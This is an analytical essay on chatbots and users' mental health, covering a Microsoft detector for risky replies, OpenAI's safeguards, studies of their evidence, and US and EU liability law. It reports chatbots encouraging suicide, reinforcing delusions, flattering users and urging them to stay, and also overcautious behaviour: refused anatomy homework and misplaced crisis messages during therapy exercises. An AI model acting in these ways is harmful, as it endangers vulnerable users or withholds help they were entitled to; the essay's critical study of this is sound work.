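To detect distress, a company has to classify what users write about their mental state. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft propose classifying the chatbot's replies instead. They argue that psychological harm depends on circumstances a developer can't see and may build up over many conversations, whereas the developer can observe and change the replies.

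They chose eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm. In four of them the chatbot presents itself as a kind of person, by claiming to be conscious, to have lived a human life, to have a body or to feel emotions. The other four are:

- asking the user to stay or return for the chatbot's own sake
- presenting itself as better than human company or as a substitute for it
- promising to agree with the user whatever the evidence
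- helping the user spy on other people or expose their private information

The detector works in two stages, because using a large language model to check every reply would be expensive. First, software converts the reply into 3,072 numbers that represent its content, and a simple statistical model uses them to score the reply for each behaviour. The researchers set the thresholds low enough to catch at least 90% of the examples they used for tuning. Replies that score above a threshold go to a large language model, which classifies each one three times, and the detector uses the majority result. It reports a behaviour only if both stages find it.

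The researchers trained the first stage on 47,062 replies, most of which came from attempts to provoke the eight behaviours. They then tested the whole detector on replies that a person had labelled. Averaged over the eight behaviours, 86% of its flags were right (precision) and it found 76% of the examples (recall). It was weakest on claims of emotion.

The 86% precision is not comparable with the 12% in the earlier calculation, because the Microsoft test set contained many more examples of the behaviours than ordinary conversation does. The same detector will usually have lower precision where the behaviour is rarer. Only one person labelled the replies, so the test doesn't measure how often other people would have disagreed with the labels.

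Akpinar and colleagues also tried the detector on real conversations. In published excerpts from the delusional conversations behind DelusionEval, 97% of its flags were right. In chats that Replika users had posted online, the estimate was 76%, with a wide margin of error. On a random sample from WildChat, the public collection of ordinary chats, the first stage cut the large model's work by 97%, so monitoring at scale looks affordable. However, the paper reports that the two-stage detector flagged 1.5% of WildChat replies and the large model alone only 0.4%. A detector that needs the large model's agreement should not flag more than the large model does, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

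In the DelusionEval conversations, the behaviours came in clusters. After a reply that showed one of them, the next reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as average to show it again. This supports counting flags over a whole conversation, since thirty affectionate remarks may mean a lot even if a single one would mean nothing. It does not show that one such reply leads to the next, because the same pattern would appear if a few users had asked their chatbots to behave this way throughout.

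The detector cannot show that anyone was harmed, or even that these behaviours cause harm. The researchers acknowledge this and call for studies that link the model's behaviour to users' health. Their list of eight behaviours also omits endorsing a delusion and helping with suicide, which is a large gap for the cases discussed here. The detector would not flag a chatbot that told a paranoid man his mother was plotting against him, unless the chatbot also promised to take his side whatever happened.

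Akpinar and colleagues warn against using the flags to judge particular users or conversations, so the method cannot replace crisis detection. It is better suited to monitoring the model. If the share of replies that beg users to stay doubled after an update, a company with ChatGPT's traffic could notice within a day, without waiting for complaints or classifying anyone's state of mind.

### The safeguards in use, and the evidence for them

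In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that switches to a more careful model when a conversation becomes sensitive. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch is temporary and applies message by message, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The tests described above suggest that the newer models give better replies, but OpenAI does not seem to have published any test of the switching itself, such as a measure of how many dangerous messages it misses. Switching by message also works badly when no single message looks alarming, as in many delusional spirals.

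OpenAI has tried to fix part of that weakness. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that the system keeps for a limited time and uses in later conversations. In difficult tests that ran across several conversations, safe replies improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In long single conversations, the company's updates improved safe replies by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

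The company did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different numbers of people with a bad reply. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors, and a false note that someone had been suicidal could affect later conversations. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. The work covers self-harm and violence but not delusion.

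ChatGPT shows break reminders during some long sessions, but no published trial seems to have tested whether they help chatbot users. The nearest evidence comes from studies of other apps, summarised in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026). In those studies, reminders, time limits and similar obstacles reduced distraction and mindless scrolling, but also annoyed people. In Chen and Gero's own experiment, 24 people did short writing tasks with chatbots made deliberately awkward to use. One chatbot's answer, for example, disappeared after 15 seconds. Every obstacle made the work slower and harder, and participants changed their habits to get round them. The experiment did not include break reminders or anyone in distress.

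A reminder to take a break may be welcome to someone scrolling out of boredom, but probably not to a manic user at four in the morning, and the chatbot's next question invites the user to continue. Participants in the study by Vecchione and colleagues complained that the chatbot always tried to have the last word. When one told it to stop asking questions, it still replied, promising not to bother her.

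The evidence for reminding users that a chatbot is not human is discouraging. Researchers writing in MSUToday (2026) point out that people who feel close to a chatbot generally already know it is not human and become attached anyway. The same team warns in UWM's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* that such a reminder could deepen the distress of someone who came to the chatbot out of loneliness. The team bases this warning on related research and says more work is needed.

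**Age estimation.** ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the age of the account, the times of day it is used and the user's stated age. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), likely minors get a version with less violent, sexual and self-harm content, as do users whose age is uncertain. Adults who are given this version can leave it by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company.

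OpenAI gave no accuracy figure in that announcement. The Decoder, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, said that the system mistook minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases and that about 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week. If 12% of those minors passed as adults, the system would miss about 12 million of them. It would still direct the other 88 million to the teenage version, and many of them would otherwise have used the adult one. The system may have improved since then, and these figures do not show whether the teenage version reduces self-harm.

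Parents who link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's can set quiet hours, switch off some features and receive alerts about possible self-harm. Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) tested these controls in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* by having adults use a child's account while the researchers watched the linked parent's inbox. Conversations about physical harm produced the most alerts, but did so only intermittently. Conversations about fraud, hate speech, malware and invasions of privacy produced none. ChatGPT also refused harmless homework questions, including some about anatomy, without telling the parent.

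The missing alerts for physical harm are the most worrying result, but they are hard to interpret. Trained staff at OpenAI review a conversation before contacting parents, and they may have decided that some of these invented children were not in danger. Another model had written the original prompts, and the researchers did not check them against real children's messages. The study shows that parents cannot assume a child is safe because they have received no alert, but it does not show how often the system would miss a real child in crisis.

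**Trusted contacts and human review.** Since May 2026 adults have been able to name one person whom OpenAI may alert. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the process has several steps:

1. The user nominates an adult, who must accept within a week.
2. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start that conversation.
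3. Trained reviewers read the case, which the company aims to do within an hour.
4. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message with the general reason and advice, but no transcript.

The design handles false alarms sensibly, because the user has agreed in advance and a person checks every alert. OpenAI bases it on evidence that social connection protects against suicide, but that doesn't show that an automated message does. The company has not reported how many people have signed up, how many alerts were right or what happened afterwards. An hour may be too long, since the wish to die can come and go within hours. The feature doesn't cover delusion, and a person who is becoming paranoid may already have removed the contact.

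Human review is also hard to extend to everyone. If OpenAI applied the two checks described earlier to all of its 1.2 billion weekly users, about 2.7 million alarms a week would remain. Reviewing each for five minutes would take about 5,500 full-time staff. OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team, so they must be seeing far fewer cases, either because few users have enrolled or because the software passes on only the most alarming conversations. OpenAI has not said how many suicidal users fall below the software's threshold for human review.

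### The case against heavy intervention

The strongest practical objection to alerting a reviewer or a relative is that people may stop confiding. Participants in the study by Vecchione and colleagues turned to chatbots because therapy was expensive, they didn't want to burden their friends, or they felt ashamed. One felt judged by people even when he knew they weren't judging him. Some already used temporary chats or chose a company whose privacy policy they preferred. If users learn that writing about suicide can trigger an alert, some will avoid the subject or move to a service that doesn't monitor conversations, and the company would then mainly be protecting the people with the least to hide.

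Nobody has measured how large this effect is. It would be smaller for a gentle reply than for a phone call to a parent, and some people may confide more if they know help will come.

Monitoring reduces users' privacy even when nobody acts on it. Vecchione and colleagues point out that chats with a general chatbot lack the protection that American law gives to medical records, and that a court can order a company to hand them over. A record that someone seemed suicidal could matter in a custody dispute or an insurance claim. Age checks create a similar problem. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reports that OpenAI has called them "a privacy compromise for adults" but considers the tradeoff worthwhile.

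Caution can also make the reply worse. A person who finally admits to wanting to die and gets a refusal and a phone number may conclude that even a machine doesn't want to hear it. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for a version of this objection.

In one test, four models responded to 250 invented scenes from prolonged exposure therapy, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which the patient describes a terrible memory in detail and stays with the distress until it becomes easier to bear. In one scene, a patient is reliving a car crash. A therapist following the method would simply ask how strong the distress is. Two of the models told the patient to breathe and that they were safe, and one also mentioned the emergency services. This reassurance, though kind in most conversations, interrupts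 the treatment and teaches the patient to avoid the memory.

Three other models judged the replies and, across the study, flagged 274 cases in which a model inserted crisis resources where they did not belong. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite repeatedly treated memories as present emergencies, and in one scene it told a patient recalling a hostage situation to obey the police. The small model GPT-OSS-20B gave 20 empty or nearly empty replies, 16 of them to patients whose condition seemed to be getting worse.

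The researchers also used 146 exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which the model helps a patient question an unhelpful thought. All four models did well. When the researchers added a remark about self-harm to 29 exercises, Claude Sonnet 4.6 inserted safety language in 31% of its replies, up from 0.7%, and GPT-OSS-20B left more exercises unfinished. The other two models barely changed.

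The experiment cannot support the title's claim that safety training caused these failures, because the researchers did not compare versions of the same model with and without that training. No clinician graded the replies, and the judging models disagreed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average score of 0.52 for therapeutic appropriateness, while GPT-5.4 gave 0.90. The sharpest drop, in scenes of imminent risk, is based on six scenes, and the paper gives two different scores for Sonnet in them, 0.72 and 0.33. Some of the supposed failures are also debatable, since many therapists would want to ask about safety if a patient mentioned hurting themselves during an exercise about housework.

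Few people undergo exposure therapy with ChatGPT, so the study provides little evidence of how often caution does harm. It shows that the same safe-sounding sentence can be right for one person and wrong for another. Sonnet accounted for only 2 of the 274 misplaced crisis messages, which suggests that a model can learn to tell a memory from an emergency.

Akpinar and colleagues add that suppressing a behaviour completely can hide how often the system is wrong and push users towards less restrictive services. None of this is a reason to help someone harm themselves. The model can refuse that part of a request and keep talking to the person, which is how OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to respond.

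### Whether crisis detection comes too late

Some critics think these safeguards intervene too late. Vecchione and colleagues argue that by the time a user sees a crisis message, the chatbot may already have become a daily habit, confirmed a one-sided view of the user's life and taken the place of other people. Most of their participants had first used chatbots for work or study and drifted into personal matters without noticing. One realised what had happened only when she asked herself why a conversation had upset her so much. Diary entries described sessions of up to four hours.

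The researchers recommend acting earlier. A chatbot could help users stop at points they have chosen, elaborate less when a conversation grows long or repetitive, and direct heavy users in distress to other help. The pattern of use would trigger these steps, so the chatbot would not have to decide whether anyone was suicidal.

The study supports its description of drift better than its proposed changes, which it did not test. It followed 18 volunteers and excluded people in acute distress, so it cannot show how many users who drift into reliance later reach a crisis. Experiments with simulated users offer a little support for acting early. In the SIM-VAIL study, correcting a chatbot's first seriously bad reply slightly improved the later ones. One correction is unlikely to be enough if the model goes back to agreeing with everything the user says.

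Early measures also avoid much of the detection problem. If a chatbot stops inviting another question after three hours, it will inconvenience some programmers and novelists, but it won't expose anyone's secrets or send anyone to a user's home. Companies could test whether this helps. OpenAI already compares versions of ChatGPT by how often people return, and it could randomly give some users a firmer stopping point and count how many all-night sessions follow. It would also need to ask a sample of these users what they did next, because a person who closes ChatGPT at midnight may go to sleep or open another chatbot.

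## What the law treats as foreseeable

Some argue that developers are not responsible for these harms because nobody could have foreseen them. Negligence law does largely limit responsibility to foreseeable harms, but it requires much less foresight than people who make this argument assume. Strict product liability can also make a company pay for harm from a danger that no reasonable company would have known about.

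Courts have decided very little about chatbots. Mondaq, which publishes articles by lawyers, reported in 2026 that courts had not adopted a general theory of duty or defect for generative AI. The relevant rules come mostly from older cases about barges, asbestos and radio stations, and the families and companies disagree about how to apply them.

### How much foresight negligence requires

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it and thereby caused the harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand considered a barge that had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was away. He reasoned that the owner was careless if the burden of a precaution (*B*) was smaller than the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss (*L*):

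*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose testing a chatbot with simulated suicidal users costs $10 million a year. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at a little over $13 million when it decides which safety measures are worth their cost. At that value, the tests are worthwhile if they prevent about three deaths every four years. The developer needs to know only whether the tests would probably prevent that many, not the precise death rate. A tiny risk per conversation is a weak excuse for skipping the tests when a product has more than a billion users, because one precaution protects all of them.

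If a precaution makes the chatbot refuse to talk to people in distress, the harm to them counts as part of the burden, along with the money spent. Juries rarely do this arithmetic. In California, they decide what a reasonably careful person would have done.

A 1963 House of Lords case from Edinburgh shows how precisely a defendant must foresee the harm. Post Office workers left a manhole open, surrounded by paraffin lamps, and an eight-year-old boy went exploring with one of the lamps. The lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion that burned him badly. The court held the defendant liable because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not.

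California's Supreme Court took a similar approach in 2011. A supermarket's truck driver had stopped beside a freeway for a snack, and a man died when his pickup left the road and hit the truck. The court asked whether stopping there was the kind of conduct that could lead to a collision, rather than whether the driver could have predicted this particular one. It held that the usual duty of care applied.

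By this standard, OpenAI had to foresee that its chatbot might encourage suicidal users, a danger it had listed in March 2023, but not what would happen to Adam Raine. For delusion, foreseeability depends largely on how specifically a court describes the harm. By the end of 2023 a developer could have foreseen that a chatbot might worsen a psychosis, but probably not that it would convince an accountant with no history of mental illness that reality was simulated. Plaintiffs will prefer the broad description and companies the narrow one, and no rule fixes how specific it should be.

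### Taking the victim as found

A defendant who carelessly injures someone is liable even if a healthier person would have recovered. In a 1984 New York case, a carpenter suffered minor injuries in a car crash and then had a psychotic breakdown. Medical experts testified that the crash had aggravated an existing illness. The trial judge threw out the jury's $500,000 award, but an appeals court restored it.

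This rule matters because many of the people suing OpenAI, or the relatives whose harm they are suing over, were ill before they used ChatGPT. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a plaintiff with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. If he can prove that OpenAI was careless and that this made him worse, his earlier illness will not defeat the claim. For the same reason, Adam Raine's earlier risk factors are not a complete defence.

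However, the rule determines how much a careless defendant must pay and does not help prove that the defendant was careless. Sending a reply that would harm only one unusually sensitive reader may not be careless if the developer has no reason to know about him. A defendant also pays only for the harm it added. If the illness would have led to the same death anyway, the claim fails.

Under product law, a manufacturer generally has to warn about an ingredient if a substantial number of people are allergic to it. By the same reasoning, a developer could hardly argue that suicidal users are too few to consider when perhaps 1.8 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning.

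### Defective design and missing warnings in California

Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. California's Supreme Court set out two tests for a defective design in 1978, in a case about a loader that injured its operator. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a reasonably foreseeable use, or if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits were greater.

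Under California law, a jury may weigh a product's dangers with hindsight, so a company can be held liable even for dangers it could not have known about before release.

A chatbot's design is harder to define than a loader's, because nobody programs each reply. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying developers do not know precisely why a model chooses certain words. The plaintiffs partly avoid this difficulty by attacking general features. Their petition, attached to the San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists persistent memory, human mannerisms, sycophancy and constant availability. A California law in force since January 2026 also bars developers from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, although they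 can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

OpenAI's more basic objection is that ChatGPT is not a product. Its court filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to National Law Review, and strict product liability does not apply to services. A 2023 California ruling gives this objection some support. In the *Social Media Cases*, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court rejected product liability claims against social media companies but allowed a negligence claim to continue. If courts treat ChatGPT the same way, the families will have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

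Plaintiffs might still be able to argue that the developer should have warned them. At a later hearing in the social media litigation, Judge Kuhl gave the example of a dry cleaner, which provides a service but has to warn customers about fumes (Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Addiction Bid Gets Skeptical Judge Hearing*).

Foreseeability matters more for warnings than for design. California's Supreme Court held in a 1991 asbestos case that a manufacturer must warn of dangers it knew about or could have known about from the best generally recognised scientific knowledge of the time. The risk to suicidal users probably met that standard when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The risk of delusion is less certain, because a psychiatrist's editorial and research on flattering answers did not yet amount to generally recognised knowledge. By the summer of 2025, after widely reported cases, it would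 have been much harder for a company to argue that the risk of delusion fell short of the standard.

A plaintiff must also show that a warning would have made a difference. ChatGPT's repeated referrals to crisis lines do not settle this, because they addressed the user's condition, not the chatbot's risks. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, says his son would not have touched ChatGPT had he known of a risk (Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)).

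### Suicide and misuse as breaks in causation

Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own decision, which broke the causal link between the defendant's conduct and the death. In 1881 the US Supreme Court held that a railroad was not responsible for the suicide of a passenger it had injured in a collision eight months earlier.

California now makes exceptions. In a 1960 case, a man's family alleged that the defendants had deliberately threatened and humiliated him until he killed himself. The appeal court allowed the claim. It added that a defendant who was only careless could also be liable if the injury caused a suicidal impulse that the victim could not control. A family relying on that exception against OpenAI would need evidence of the person's state of mind, and a long, carefully reasoned chat log could hurt its case.

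OpenAI can also point to a 1988 decision in which California's Supreme Court held that church pastors had no duty to prevent the suicide of a young man they were counselling. That decision would support a chatbot company accused only of failing to call for help. It is less useful against an allegation that the chatbot encouraged a suicide or helped to plan it.

Misuse breaks the chain of causation only if it was unforeseeable. Furniture makers, for example, have to expect people to stand on chairs. OpenAI's terms forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm, which is good evidence that the company expected some people to try. Every week, more than a million people appear to use a chatbot while suicidal, which also weakens the company's argument from its terms.

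A user's own fault can still reduce the damages. The jury in the freeway case put 90% of the blame on the man who died and 10% on the truck driver. A jury could likewise divide the blame for a death between OpenAI and the user, though it might hesitate to blame a 16-year-old in crisis.

### The ruling in *Garcia*

The fullest ruling so far on a death allegedly caused by a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 the court refused to dismiss most of her claims. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim, so the court made no finding about what caused his death.

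The defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him, such as a hospital has with a patient in its custody. Garcia conceded that they did not have custody of him. But Florida law imposes a duty on anyone who creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and can control it. The court held that Garcia met this standard by alleging that the defendants knew of the dangers when they released the app. They did not have to foresee what would happen to Sewell in particular.

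The court treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, such as its human mannerisms and its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within the app. It allowed the failure-to-warn claim but dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. A settlement is not an admission of fault, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The ruling applied Florida law, so California judges may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it. Eric Goldman, a law professor and critic of such suits, thought the ruling might give plaintiffs false hope. He also thought such suits might destroy the AI industry (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*).

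### *Raine* and the coordinated cases

In February 2026 the San Francisco County Superior Court combined 12 suits against OpenAI for pretrial management. OpenAI supported this, while the Raine family and the executor of Suzanne Adams's estate opposed it. The number of suits had grown to 33 by December 1, when Focal News reported that a central question before Judge Ethan Schulman was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The court has not yet decided whether ChatGPT was defective or caused a death, as the families allege.

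The Raines argue, under both negligence and strict liability, that ChatGPT was badly designed and lacked proper warnings. They are also suing for wrongful death and under California's law against unfair business practices (MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*). OpenAI denies liability, citing Adam's alleged misuse of ChatGPT, his earlier risk factors and the chatbot's many referrals to help.

The system's more than 100 referrals are probably OpenAI's best evidence that it took care, and a jury could conclude that it repeatedly directed Adam to help. But the referrals also show that the system detected danger each time. The family can ask why the conversations continued, and OpenAI will need a better answer than that it could not have known of the danger.

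Causation may be the hardest part of the family's case. California requires the defendant's conduct to have been a substantial factor in the harm, but it doesn't have to be the only one. Population statistics cannot show whether ChatGPT affected Adam, but the full conversations might show whether his plans changed after particular replies.

### When the victim is someone else

The Soelberg deaths have led to two lawsuits, one by the executor of Suzanne Adams's estate in state court and one by the administrator of her son's estate in federal court. On April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his explanation that whether GPT-4o caused the mother's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused the son's suicide. He was ruling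 only on whether the cases could run side by side, but the distinction could matter later because Adams never agreed to OpenAI's terms and nobody can say that she misused the product.

OpenAI has argued most directly about foresight in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, alleges that ChatGPT helped the accused gunman plan the attack. In her complaint, she calls ChatGPT's replies "the foreseeable result" of a system designed to keep users engaged (News From The States). OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

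That may well be true of this gunman, but under Florida's rule the question is whether OpenAI created a general and foreseeable risk. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 had already listed content useful for planning attacks as a possible harm. If OpenAI knew that some users would seek help planning attacks, its ignorance of who they were would be a weak defence to a claim about the model's design, but a stronger one to a claim that the company should have warned the police or the victims.

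Courts disagree about when someone must warn of another person's violence. California's Supreme Court held in 1976 that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A Florida appeals court refused to adopt the rule in 1991. Even where the rule applies, it concerns therapists who have heard the threat, and OpenAI may have had the threat only in a log that nobody had read.

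OpenAI's argument about causation may be stronger than its argument about foresight. A spokesman told the Associated Press that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage the crime (Fortune (2026)). If the gunman would have found the same information within minutes, Joshi will struggle to prove that the chatbot made a difference.

### What the states have to prove

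On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are better understood as one argument brought in eight courts than as eight independent investigations that reached the same result.

Florida's attorney general has brought a separate case under a state law against deceptive and unfair business practices. He accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT and releasing it "despite knowing the danger" (Florida Attorney General). In September he asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*).

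A state suing over deception compares what the company knew with what it told the public. It usually does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest thing to prove in the families' cases. Internal test results matter more in a deception suit, because a safety claim is much more misleading if the company's own tests contradict it. The allegations about what OpenAI knew still need to be proven.

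### Whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech

Companies also argue that the First Amendment's protection of speech bars many of these claims. In 1975 California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station that had offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find him had killed another driver by forcing him off the road. In 1988, however, a California appeal court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. It held that the First Amendment protected the songs and that the suicide was not foreseeable.

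The court in the Osbourne case stressed that Osbourne had recorded the songs years earlier and had not urged any particular listener to act. A chatbot's reply is closer to the radio contest in that respect, because it responds to one person, who may have just said he wants to die. But nobody at OpenAI wrote the chatbot's reply, whereas the radio station's staff chose their own words.

In *Garcia*, the court held that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive speech, but it was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The court doubted whether words generated by a language model express a human choice. The free-speech group FIRE calls this analysis "cursory" and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades (FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*). FIRE has a point, because if no AI output counts as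 speech, a government could punish a chatbot company for letting users read criticism of that government.

A court could protect chatbot output in general and still allow some of these suits. A rule requiring age checks or limiting how much a chatbot remembers does not depend on the opinions the chatbot expresses. Sycophancy is a harder case because it results from training but reaches users only as words. A claim that a model agrees with whatever the user believes, true or false, is more likely to survive than one that would require a jury to punish a particular view of death. OpenAI has also raised the First Amendment in the Florida State University case, and Joshi has replied that it does not shield the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

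### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) settles some questions that are still contested in American courts. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier products remain under a 1985 directive. Replacing an existing chatbot's model may bring the chatbot under the new rules, because a substantially modified product can count as a new one.

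The directive defines software as a product even when customers use it over the internet, so a company cannot avoid the directive by calling its chatbot a service. Injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. Courts consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users when judging whether it is defective.

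A court can presume a defect or causal link that is too technically complex for the victim to prove, provided the victim shows that it is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

The directive may not cover a chatbot's harmful replies, because its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. The EU's Court of Justice had already held in 2021 that a newspaper was not defective because a health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer might argue that a harmful reply is also bad information. The victim would answer that the defect is in the software that produced the reply, which seems the better argument when the complaint is about a chatbot's general tendency to flatter.

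The directive's closest equivalent to the argument from unforeseeability is a defence under which a company is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. Member states may limit or exclude this defence. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the company itself knew. For a product the company still controls, such as a chatbot on its own servers, the standard also includes knowledge that appears after release.

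An English case under the 1985 directive shows how hard the defence can be to use. Patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions, some of them before any screening test could identify infected blood. In 2001 the High Court held that the suppliers could not rely on the defence, because they knew some bags were infected even though they could not tell which. The decision does not bind EU courts. But if they follow its reasoning, a developer that knows some conversations will go badly wrong cannot use the defence on the grounds that it could not tell which.

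The defence is therefore unlikely to succeed against a claim that a chatbot released after December 9, 2026 encouraged suicide, reinforced a delusion or fostered harmful dependence. Researchers have published tests for all three, and OpenAI has reported how often they occur in real use. A developer could hardly argue that a failure was too rare to find if 30,000 well-designed tests would probably have revealed it.

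The defence might work for a new kind of harm that no existing test or theory pointed to. It might also work for a failure that appears only after months of use, if the developer could show that no available method would have found it. Even then, the developer would have to act once the evidence appeared. Most victims will find it harder to prove that the chatbot was defective and made them ill than to overcome this defence.

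### Whether liability would discourage testing

Some people fear that liability would punish the developers who look hardest for problems, because their records become evidence against them. The *Garcia* ruling partly supports this fear. Garcia alleged that Google's employees had researched the dangers of the company's language models and warned about them. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that these allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was defective. Such knowledge would be harder to allege against a company that had never done the research.

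Something like this may already have happened at Meta. In 2025, current and former employees told Congress that Meta's lawyers had blocked or altered research into children's safety in virtual reality after earlier leaks damaged the company. Meta denied suppressing research.

But ignorance is a poor defence where the law asks what a company should have known, and it is no defence to a strict liability claim over design. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous fault. Testing for it costs $1 million, and fixing it costs another $5 million. If the developer releases the faulty model, victims will sue for $100 million and win with probability *c*. The average costs are:

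Testing and fixing: $1 million + 0.2 × $5 million = $2 million

Not testing: 0.2 × $100 million × *c* = $20 million × *c*

Testing costs a developer less than not testing if victims have more than a 10% chance of winning. If the test finds only half of the faults, that threshold rises to 15%. If the law excused every developer that had not found the fault, victims would have no chance of winning against a developer that did not test, so testing would never save it money. A rule based on what the developer actually foresaw would therefore discourage testing more than liability does.

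A developer faces the greatest liability risk when it finds a fault and ignores it. In California, a plaintiff can win punitive damages by showing that a company consciously disregarded people's safety. In 1978, a jury awarded $125 million in such damages against Ford, which had sold the Pinto without fixing a fuel tank that failed in the company's own crash tests. The judge reduced the award to $3.5 million.

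In California, a plaintiff cannot use a later safety improvement to prove negligence, but the state's Supreme Court held in 1974 that this rule does not apply to strict liability claims. The families could therefore try to use OpenAI's October 2025 update as evidence that a safer design had been possible all along. Legislators could better protect developers that fix their products by extending the rule to strict liability claims, but this would make it harder for victims to show that a safer design existed.

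The European directive has a different weakness, which is that its disclosure rule puts more pressure on a company that hides bad test results than on one that never ran the tests. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective, but a developer that never ran a test has no results to disclose.

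## What developers owe when testing cannot rule out the harm

Even a developer with strong legal reasons to test its models will release some with dangers that the tests missed. Medicines regulators likewise expect trials to miss some dangerous side effects, so they make drug companies keep looking for them after a drug goes on sale. These regulators do not work on the last premise of the argument from unforeseeability, which is that nobody is responsible for preventing what they cannot foresee.

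### How regulators handle reactions that trials miss

If a drug kills one patient in 50,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 6% chance of including at least one such death. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 150,000 people. Few drugs would reach patients if regulators demanded trials of that size.

Instead, regulators approve the drug based on smaller trials and impose duties on the company that last as long as the drug is on sale. In the United States, the company must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days about any serious reaction not already on the label. Doctors and patients can also report reactions. The FDA can then order follow-up studies, require stronger warnings, restrict who may receive the drug or press the company to withdraw it.

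Troglitazone, a diabetes drug that Warner-Lambert launched in the US in 1997, went through most of these steps. None of the 2,510 patients who took it in the American trials had liver failure, but 1.9% had liver enzymes at more than three times the normal limit, compared with 0.6% on a placebo. Reports of liver failure began arriving within months of the launch. The company selling the drug in Britain withdrew it that December. In the US, the FDA and Warner-Lambert strengthened the warnings several times and told doctors to test patients' livers regularly, but FDA researchers later found that fewer than 5% of patients had received all the recommended tests by their third month. Warner-Lambert withdrew the drug in March 2000, by which time newer drugs offered similar benefits with less danger to the liver.

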